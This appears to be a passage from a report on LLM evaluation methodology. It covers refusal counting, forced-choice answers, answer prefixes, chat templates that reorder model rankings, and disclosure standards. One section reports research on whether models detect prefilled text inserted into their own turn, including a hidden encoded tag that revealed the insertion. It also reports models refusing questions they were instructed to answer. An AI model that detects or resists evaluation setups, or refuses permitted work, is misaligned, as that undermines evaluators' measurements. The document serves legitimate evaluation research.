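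To find refusals that the model wrote itself, evaluators often search for phrases such as "I cannot". This can overcount or undercount refusals. In the *Door-in-the-Face* study, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by matching opening words but 20.9% according to language-model judges, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. Opus 5's rate was 7.0% by matching and 11.5% according to the judges, because its refusals opened more conversationally.

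Even punctuation can affect the refusal count. In the second dataset of Kashif and colleagues, 20 of Llama's refusals to prompts about North Koreans spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the original search pattern didn't match. Including those refusals raised Llama's refusal rate for prompts about North Koreans from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for prompts about Americans.

Phrase matching did better in *RefusalBench*, where it agreed with a panel of three language models on 97.3% of 150 replies. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that phrase matching missed. Since accuracy varies this much between models and prompts, evaluators need to check a sample of each model's replies by hand.

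Some replies contain both an objection and an answer. Mallari and colleagues asked models to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, and added the opening "if I had to choose between 'yes' and 'no' my answer would be" as an assistant message. GPT-4o still sometimes wrote several paragraphs on why it couldn't make a reliable prediction, then answered "yes". Mallari and colleagues call this a soft refusal. An accuracy test can use the answer, but a search for refusal phrases could easily discard the reply.

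Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category between refusal and compliance. *RefusalBench* uses a five-level scale, on which 15.8% of replies complied partially, with caveats or omissions. The overall refusal rate is 31.5% if those replies count as answers and 47.3% if they count as refusals.

Before scoring, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classifies each reply as valid, a deflection, a hedge, a refusal, malformed, an error or truncated. This helps because the remedies differ. An evaluator can resend a request after a network error or raise the token limit after a truncated reply, but neither step helps with a refusal.

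*EnigmaForge* (2026), a test with puzzles hidden in stories, shows how much a single accuracy figure could leave out. Each model had 600 attempts. Kimi K3 lost 157 of them to transport failures, in which the request or reply didn't get through. A content filter blocked 585 of Fable 5.1's attempts, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that reached it, including some of the hardest in the test.

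## When a forced answer misrepresents the model

Forcing a model to answer avoids most of the missing data caused by refusals and unreadable replies, but it may produce an answer the model wouldn't otherwise have given. A model can pick an option when none is correct, or take a side on a question where it would normally stay neutral. If the evaluator forces the answer by writing the start of the reply, the model may also detect that it didn't write those words and respond differently.

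### Questions with no correct option

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple additions with two wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. Every prompt told the model to reply only with A or B. One version warned that the answer might not be listed, another gave no warning, and a third told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong. The researchers credited replies that pointed out the problem or gave the true sum. For comparison, they also ran the questions with one correct option.

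| Model | Warned | No warning | Told to choose | Accuracy with a correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100.0% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100.0% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, chat | 53.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 89.1% |

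GPT-4o always picked the right sum when it was listed, but almost never objected when it was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected almost every time after a warning and almost never without one, so it could detect the problem but, without a warning, followed the format instruction anyway. The third version tells the model to pick an option, so a model that picks one is only following instructions. Llama 3.1-405B objected more often in that version than with no warning, perhaps because its instruction implies that both options could be wrong.

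Góral and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful can weaken its judgement, because the base version of Qwen2-Math did much better than the chat version. But a base model that ignores the format instruction and writes the sum also earns credit, so part of the gap may exist because the base model follows instructions less closely. Chat training also doesn't always lower scores. With no warning, DeepSeekMath-7B scored 92% as a base model, 12% after instruction tuning and 100% after further training on human preferences.

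The researchers also replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one of the nouns, but Llama 3.1-405B and the base Qwen2-Math never did. Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that a fast route to an option letter may cause both this behaviour and the suppression of refusals, but they tested only refusals.

Newer models make the same mistake less often. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. They asked models to reason first and to write "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. A correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0, so abstaining was always the best choice.

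| Model | Accuracy with the correct option | Chose a wrong option after its removal | The same, on questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run of the ordinary test, so ignorance can't explain most of these errors. Accuracy on the ordinary test also predicts them poorly. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini scored within a point of each other on that test, but GPT-4.1-mini chose a wrong option three times as often.

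Changing the penalty from half a point to 2 points made little difference, but the wording of the instruction mattered more. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the penalty, and 9.1% of the time when the prompt also included a note that there might be no valid option.

All these models could reason and abstain, but first-token scoring allows neither. If a test question has no correct option, the software still records a letter, and the evaluator never sees any objection the model might have written. This does little harm to a carefully checked test, but it makes faulty questions harder to find.

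### Opinions that a model wouldn't volunteer

An opinion question has no answer key, so a forced answer doesn't show whether the model would have taken that position if it hadn't been forced to choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that had used the test on language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

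Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and options without any such demand. Zephyr-7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, gave one 75.8% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. The models stressed in 95 of them that they couldn't express an opinion, but they still argued both sides of the proposition in 63 and one side in 22. They refused to answer in only 6. Forcing a choice would therefore have mostly replaced discussion rather than refusals.

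They also tried four increasingly forceful prompts, the last of which said that the user's grandmother would die. Mistral complied every time, while the two GPT-4 versions gave almost no valid answers under any of them.

In another test, GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote about each proposition in settings such as a blog post or a podcast. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. The written version also required a clear stance, so being forced to take a side can't fully explain these reversals.

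Allowing neutral answers tests the effect of forcing more directly. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also titled *Mind the Gap*, like the whitespace study, asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When "Equal Preference" and "Depends" were available, models chose one of them in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A forced test would have recorded all of those answers as preferences.

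The researchers then checked whether each model's ranking of 16 values matched its forced choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the value comparisons allowed neutral answers and the ranking used only the decisive ones, apparently because this removed noise from weak preferences. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to build a reliable ranking.

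A missing neutral option can also create an apparent bias. An earlier study forced models to choose between saving people from different countries and found that they valued some nationalities above others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared every pair of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral point and on a five-point scale with one. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but the five-point scale produced much more even scores.

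Forcing an answer doesn't always misrepresent a model's preferences. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added options such as "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias. This rarely changed a model's measured preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and the remaining definite answers followed much the same pattern as the forced ones. A forced test can therefore measure the direction of a preference correctly without showing how often the model would have declined to express it.

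Chat models have leaned left in many tests that force an answer. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that this may be an artefact of the format, because the chat model it studied gave balanced replies to all 84 open-ended prompts. Other models are less balanced. When *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 Swedish political issues, GPT's responses were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50. A test that allowed only agreement or disagreement would hide that difference.

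Even two forced-choice tests can give different results for the same model. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and then asked them to vote yes or no in 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, the eight leading models in the comparison generally agreed most with left-wing parties. In the referendums, most agreed more with centrist parties. The reduction from four possible answers to two may explain part of the change. Grok voted no in 45 of the 48, at similar rates on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a preference for the status quo than a political leaning.

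Barmettler left a ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of the voting analysis because it refused 98% of the referendum questions in the main condition, despite an instruction to answer only yes or no. Forcing it to vote would have replaced those refusals with choices it almost never made when it could refuse.

### Testing whether a model recognizes inserted text

An answer prefix raises a separate problem because the model has to continue words it didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) tests whether models can distinguish such text from their own.

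A model might reject harmful text for being harmful, without recognizing that someone else wrote it. The researchers therefore used 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether the model preferred tea or coffee, and worded each in seven ways. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such questions. Eight models had enough to be included in the study.

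The researchers inserted three kinds of text:

- **Thinking:** the start of some reasoning, cut off mid-sentence. Claude received this in a visible thinking block in its reply, which isn't the same as its normal hidden reasoning.
- **Direct answer:** about 25 words that began the reply and argued for one option, also cut off mid-sentence.
- **Past turn:** a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

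To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning. To measure resistance, they had another model judge whether the reply moved away from the position in the inserted text. A model can resist without detecting the insertion, by returning to its usual preference.

The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its preference.

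| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never identified its own text as inserted. It usually went along with an inserted direct answer, even when it later recognised the insertion. When the inserted text was in a past turn, Opus rarely detected it but often changed its answer. Opus could also start resisting partway through a reply. After an inserted opening that praised colour-coded folders, it finished the sentence and then wrote, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels".

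Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 66% of inserted direct answers, while four other models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost no insertions of any kind.

### What stronger questioning reveals

The rates of 9% to 35% understate what Opus can detect, because it had to answer the detection question immediately. Under the strongest questioning tried, it detected about 95% of the inserted thinking. It also got better at detecting the other two kinds of text when it could reason first, or when it was told how a prefix works and what signs to look for. Detection fell in every case when the question didn't mention tampering.

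A warning in the system message raised Opus's detection by 24 to 28 points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points. In the past-turn condition, it also made Opus move away from its own genuine earlier answer more often, 12% of the time compared with 1% without the warning.

Evaluators don't ordinarily warn the model or ask it who wrote the text. In another experiment, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and asked models to continue. Almost none mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. An evaluator therefore can't rule out recognition just because a model doesn't mention it. But a high detection rate when models are asked doesn't show that recognition affects scores in an ordinary test.

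### Style, preferences and hidden tags

To see what drives detection and resistance, the researchers had other models rewrite the inserted text in their own styles while keeping its argument. This multiplied the odds that Opus would detect the text by 4.7 but had little or no effect on whether Opus resisted it. When the text argued against Opus's preference, the odds of detection rose by a factor of only 1.7, but the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32. Style made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate.

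Opus detected inserted text less often when the writer had five of Opus's own replies to imitate. Detection fell from 34% to 6% for thinking, from 35% to zero for direct answers and from 9% to zero for past turns. Resistance also fell, but by less.

Formatting can also reveal that text was inserted. The researchers used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, to ask models whether they had written the earlier assistant messages in longer transcripts. When Inspect reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it could add a tag of encoded data to the end of each one. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the model being questioned received it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence that it hadn't written the message.

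On about 100 chat transcripts, Opus's attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On 47 coding transcripts, it was 43% with the tags and 51% without them. That difference is about four transcripts and could be chance. A model's apparent ability to recognize its own writing can therefore depend partly on a software artefact. An evaluator would have to read the raw request to find the artefact, as with the template bugs that don't appear in a settings file.

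### Whether this applies to a short neutral prefix

The study provides only limited evidence about prefixes such as "The answer is", because its direct answers were several times longer and argued for a position. A neutral prefix gives the model no position to resist. When Opus explained why it had flagged a direct answer, it cited an unfamiliar voice in 77% of cases and content such as claims to have tasted food in 57%, and a prefix of three ordinary words is unlikely to contain either.

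However, a model can still detect a short prefix. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested Llama-3.1-70B on eight topics. For one, they asked it to think of a food and began its reply with "Haggis is". They told the model to report afterwards whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. It reliably detected prefixes of 4 to 15 tokens in five of the eight topics. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 disowned a single out-of-place word, "bread", as an accident.

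These prefixes were short, but they conflicted with what the model was going to say. When Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the model's stored representation of the prompt to match the inserted topic, detection almost disappeared. "The answer is" names no topic or option, so it would probably conflict less. It could still seem out of place to a model that normally works through a problem before answering.

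A prefix might also affect the answer even if nothing in the model's output mentions it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's next-token probabilities were more spread out after an off-topic prefix. In a related test, models were less certain when continuing other models' text than when continuing their own. This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In the main study of answer prefixes, a neutral prefix nearly always improved calibration, which suggests that any harm from this effect was small. But that study's models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

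Worked examples can raise the same question when they appear as earlier assistant turns, because the model didn't write those turns either. The past-turn results are the closest evidence, but they involved a full argument for one option rather than a bare letter.

### An experiment that would test it

An evaluator could separate the effect of length from the effect of taking a position by giving a model the same multiple-choice questions in five conditions:

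- no prefix
- a short neutral prefix, such as "The answer is"
- a neutral prefix of about 25 words
- a short prefix that favours a wrong option
- a 25-word prefix that argues for a wrong option

The evaluator would ask the detection question after each reply and use the replies without a prefix to measure the false-alarm rate. The evaluator would also compare the forced answers with those the model gives freely. Each model would need to be run both with and without room to write after the letter, because a model can't revise its answer if the software stops it there.

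The experiment should also measure how unexpected each prefix is. An evaluator can calculate the prefix's log-probability given the prompt, as the harness does for an answer option, and reverse the sign so that a higher number means a more unexpected prefix.

When a model would have written exactly the same words itself, with no hidden reasoning before them, the inserted and natural versions are the same string of tokens, so the model cannot tell them apart. Detection should therefore be rare for prefixes with low surprise and become more common as surprise increases. Longer prefixes also tend to have higher total surprise, so the evaluator would need to compare prefixes of similar length.

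If models are more likely to detect a surprising prefix, even a neutral one, evaluators could use the opening each model is most likely to write itself. If answers change only when the prefix favours an option, a neutral prefix would be safe for measuring accuracy, even with a model that can detect the insertion.

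## How format choices change the ranking of model families

Format choices help some models more than others, so they can change which model family looks stronger. On MMLU, either an answer prefix or a format instruction moves Gemma-2-9B from last place among eight models to second.

### Eight models ranked four ways

The table ranks the eight chat models that Cappelletti and colleagues tested on MMLU. The first three columns use ordinary first-token scoring. The last column also uses the prefix but applies the stricter rule that the most probable token in the whole vocabulary must be a valid option.

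| Model | Plain | Format instruction | Prefix | Prefix, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% (1st) | 78.8% (1st) | 79.7% (1st) | 37.0% (7th) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% (2nd) | 68.3% (3rd) | 69.1% (3rd) | 66.1% (2nd) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% (3rd) | 58.1% (5th) | 66.0% (5th) | 40.7% (6th) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% (4th) | 63.7% (4th) | 68.4% (4th) | 64.0% (3rd) |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1% (5th) | 57.0% (6th) | 63.9% (6th) | 41.7% (5th) |
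| Zephyr-7B | 57.5% (6th) | 55.9% (7th) | 58.8% (7th) | 52.9% (4th) |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9% (7th) | 48.1% (8th) | 52.4% (8th) | 34.9% (8th) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% (8th) | 70.2% (2nd) | 72.1% (2nd) | 71.4% (1st) |

Under plain scoring, Gemma-2-9B is 29 points behind Llama-3.1-8B, but it leads by 6.5 points with the instruction and by 3.7 with the prefix. Most of its deficit therefore came from the format, in particular from Gemma starting every answer with "The".

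Gemma-7B behaves the same way, but the prefix raised its score by only 6.5 points and it finished last. The format may still be lowering its score, because even with the prefix its most probable token was a valid option on only 56% of questions. Still, the two results show that an evaluator can't apply the same correction to every model in a family.

The instruction that raised Gemma-2-9B's score lowered the scores of both Mistral models, Ministral by 5.1 points and Mistral-Nemo by 7.0. Plain scoring puts Mistral-Nemo 2.0 points ahead of Llama, and the instruction puts it 5.6 points behind, almost entirely because Mistral-Nemo's score fell. With the prefix, Mistral-Nemo and Llama both score higher than under plain scoring, but Llama improves more and leads by 2.4 points. If the study used all 14,042 MMLU questions, the margin of error on such a gap is about 1 point, so the reversal is unlikely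 to be due to chance. An evaluator who added the instruction to be fair to Gemma would have put Mistral's models at a disadvantage.

All eight models rank in the same order under the instruction, the prefix, and the average over the study's ten prefix wordings. This agreement is stronger evidence for the order than any single column. The strict rule gives a very different order, with Phi-4 falling from first to seventh, because Phi-4's most probable token was usually not an option letter. When it was, the letter was correct about 90% of the time. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, but the strict score clearly reflects how Phi-4 starts a reply more than how well it can answer the questions.

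### Identical text for every model

The simplest policy is to send every model the same characters. The evaluator then can't favour a model by writing it a better prompt, and anyone can recreate the input without finding each model's template. The policy also lets the evaluator give base models, which usually have no chat template, the same test as chat models.

The same prompt format doesn't suit every model equally well. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, compares two ways of asking multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model sees lettered options, and software compares the probabilities of the letters. In the second, the model sees only the question, and software compares the probabilities of the full answers.

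On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 8 weakest of 15 base models scored close to chance when answering with letters but above chance when answering with full answers. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with full answers. Using letters for all the models would therefore make the weak ones look alike, while using full answers would greatly understate the strong ones' ability.

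Published comparisons of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge also vary with the answer format. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared full answers, gave them 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta, which used answer letters, reported 67.6% and 78.6%. The newer, smaller model looks no better than the older one on the leaderboard, but 11 points better in Meta's figures.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, argue for giving base and chat models identical text when comparing them. They wanted to find out which of 305 models were related, for example because one was fine-tuned from another. They gave each model 600 prompts, converted its replies into numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a classifier to recognize related pairs.

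The researchers prompted the chat models both with and without the chat template. Leaving out the template raised the classifier's accuracy with all three text encoders, from 91.9% to 93.0%, from 93.2% to 95.8%, and from 93.4% to 94.5%. They conclude that raw prompts are fairer because they give chat models the same completion-style interface as base models.

The evidence for this is thin. The study had 166 pairs and kept a fifth of them for testing, so a single pair changes the accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and results varied by around 5 points between repeated runs. The accuracy also measures how well the classifier spots related models, not how well the models answer questions. A chat model without its template may well resemble its base model more closely, which would make it easier to identify the base model. But if the template brings out skills the model learned in chat training,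 leaving it out would hide the difference that a capability test is meant to measure.

### Each model's native format

A native format is closer to how people use a chat model. The developer has already chosen it, so the evaluator doesn't need to tune it, and no model gains an advantage from extra tuning. Comparing models in their native formats is probably right for someone choosing between finished products.

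Using chat templates is less suitable for comparing what the models themselves have learned, because some templates also add a system message, a date or an empty thinking block. A template can also lower scores on a particular test, as when Qwen3-32B fell from 40% to 1% on short mathematics answers. Templates also don't prevent a model from writing a preamble before its answer.

Evaluators must either leave out base models or compare their plain-text scores with the chat models' templated scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard kept only a model's latest run, but in the thread started by Etherll, a maintainer said the team planned to distinguish templated runs from plain-text ones. This would let readers see when a change in rank came from a change in format.

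### The best format found for each model

Searching for a good format makes most sense when an evaluation is meant to measure the best a model can do. The AAIMES Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, supports this for capability tests. It notes that results from a prompt that works badly with a model are weak evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one. Prompts may then differ between models, but the scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable.

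The drawback is that the result depends on how hard the evaluator searched. Suppose two models are equally good, both averaging 70% over all reasonable formats, and their scores vary between formats with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten formats will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

70 + 1.54 × 3 = 74.6%.

An evaluator who tries ten formats for one model and only one for an equally good model will therefore report, on average, a lead of almost 5 points for the first. Developers are especially likely to make this mistake when they compare their own model, whose format they know well, with a rival's.

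The size of the advantage depends on the test. On MMLU, the standard deviation across the ten prefixes was below 1 point for every model, so by the same calculation, choosing the best of the ten would add at most about 1.5 points. That is still more than the 0.7-point gap between Qwen and Llama with the default prefix. On Moral Stories, where Mistral-Nemo's standard deviation was 9 points, searching for the best prefix could change the ranking completely.

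One remedy is to try the same list of formats on every model. Gu and colleagues do this on a small scale by testing each model with both answer letters and full answers and keeping the higher score. The list can still favour a family if it contains only formats that suit that family, but readers can at least see which formats were included.

Another remedy is to choose the format using different questions from those in the final evaluation. Otherwise, a format can score best on the test questions by chance. As a starting point, the AAIMES Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, then splitting the rest of the test into 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. The tuning share can be smaller if the test is large. The Network also asks evaluators to log what they changed, why, and how the change affected results.

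A lead that appears under all three policies is much stronger evidence than one that appears under a single format.

### Separating the template from the prefix

When a study changes the template and the prefix together, readers can't tell which one changed the score. Running every combination of the two on the same questions separates their effects. The table shows invented results for one model on 400 questions. Missing answers count as wrong in the accuracy figures.

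| Condition | Accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 78% | 64% |
| Template only | 40% | 58% | 69% |
| Prefix only | 56% | 86% | 65% |
| Both | 66% | 98% | 67% |

Without a prefix, the template lowers accuracy by 10 points. With a prefix, it raises accuracy by 10 points. The average effect is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the template doesn't matter. The interaction term measures how much the template's effect depends on the prefix:

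interaction = (both − prefix only) − (template only − neither)
= (66 − 56) − (40 − 50)
= 20 points.

The prefix adds 6 points in plain text and 26 inside the template. The difference is 20 points, the same interaction as before. An interaction of zero would mean that the effects of the prefix and the template add up.

Most of the change probably comes from whether software can read the reply, since coverage ranges from 58% to 98% while accuracy on usable answers stays between 64% and 69%. The last column can't prove this, though, because the set of answered questions differs between conditions.

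**Confidence intervals.** Using the same questions also makes the effects easier to measure, because an evaluator can compare the results question by question. Suppose that adding the prefix in plain text turns 44 wrong answers into right ones and 20 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 24 of 400 questions, or 6 points. If g is the number gained, l the number lost and n the number of questions, the standard error is

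√[((g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²) / n] = √[(0.16 − 0.0036) / 400] ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 2 to 10 points. If the evaluator treated the two runs as separate samples, the interval would be about −1 to 13, and the same gain could look like chance.

The evaluator computes the interval for the interaction in the same way. For each question, the evaluator scores the four answers as 1 or 0 and applies the interaction formula to the scores, which gives a whole number from −2 to 2. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval around the 20-point interaction is about 12 to 28. This is twice as wide as the interval for the prefix alone, so a test large enough to detect a simple effect may be too small to detect an interaction.

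A format change reverses the ranking of two models when it helps the trailing model more than the leading one, by more than the gap between them. On MMLU, the prefix added 38.2 points to Gemma-2-9B and 5.3 to Llama-3.1-8B. This difference of 32.9 points turned Gemma's deficit of 29.2 into a lead of 3.7. An evaluator who runs all four conditions on both models can calculate this difference separately for the template and the prefix.

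With many models and tests, a statistical model can estimate all the effects together. NIST, the US standards agency, demonstrates one such approach in its report AI 800-3, using 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. NIST found that generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty, often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Evaluators could add template and prefix to such a statistical model as two more factors.

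The four conditions are a fair test only if nothing else changes. The evaluator has to keep the system message, worked examples, thinking setting and token limit the same, and check that the scoring software looks for the answer letter with or without a leading space, as each format requires. A plain-text prompt that ends in "Answer:" already contains something like a prefix, so it doesn't belong in the condition with neither a template nor a prefix.

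The full design also requires a model that accepts raw text, which rules out current Claude models and most other chat endpoints. For those, an evaluator can still compare results with and without a format instruction, but can't separate the template's effect from the model's.

### What evaluators are asked to disclose

Guidance on disclosure is mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 and open for comments until the end of March. The AAIMES guidance, which appeared in July, still linked to this draft.

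According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document their protocol settings and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that a statistical analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format", even though format can shift results randomly or systematically. A confidence interval from one format can therefore be narrow and still miss the score that another format would give. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to also recommend that reports show how scores change when the evaluator rewords the prompt.

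The AAIMES guidance is more specific about what to record: the model version, provider, exact code version, prompt templates, generation settings, scoring configuration, and full logs of inputs and outputs. Evaluators can keep these records without publishing them. The guidance also lists misconfigured chat templates as one cause of degraded performance that total scores can hide, and recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores.

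The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a minimum for publication that includes the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, statistical uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The settings it mentions include temperature, which controls how random the replies are, and the "system or user prompts". An answer prefix is in the assistant's turn, so an evaluator could follow that wording exactly without reporting the prefix. According to the same document, some material, such as hazardous questions, should stay private, but this is rarely a reason to withhold the format, because an evaluator can show it with a harmless question.

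OLMES is the most exact of these documents. It specifies the wording of each prompt, five fixed examples per test, the space before each option letter and the start token for models that need one. All the prompts and code are public. However, OLMES, which dates from 2024, covers only multiple-choice tests of base models. It leaves how to split a prompt into chat messages to future work, so it doesn't establish how to compare chat models from different families.

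Published results often leave out basic details needed to repeat a test, including the prompt template, temperature, token limit and reasoning setting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers and company reports. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. This figure doesn't show how often the template in particular was missing.

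Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported the same result, developers had filled in none of the fields and outside evaluators had filled in 16.6%. Readers can seldom check one source against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Reuel and colleagues' figures don't show how many of those differences came from format, and nobody can find out without the missing settings.

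### What a report must state

To let someone else reproduce a score, a report needs to give:

- the exact model version, the provider or serving software, and any compression of the model
- the test version, the questions used and the worked examples, including whether the examples were separate turns
- one complete input with its special tokens visible, including any system text or date that the template added
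- the exact answer prefix, with its spaces and its position relative to any thinking block, or a statement that there was none
- the thinking setting, sampling settings and token limit
- the scoring code, including which tokens counted as an option letter or how software extracted the answer
- coverage, the rule for refusals and unreadable replies, and any fallback model
- the number of formats tried for each model, and the questions used to choose between them
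- the number of runs, the confidence interval and, where it is safe to publish them, the results for each question
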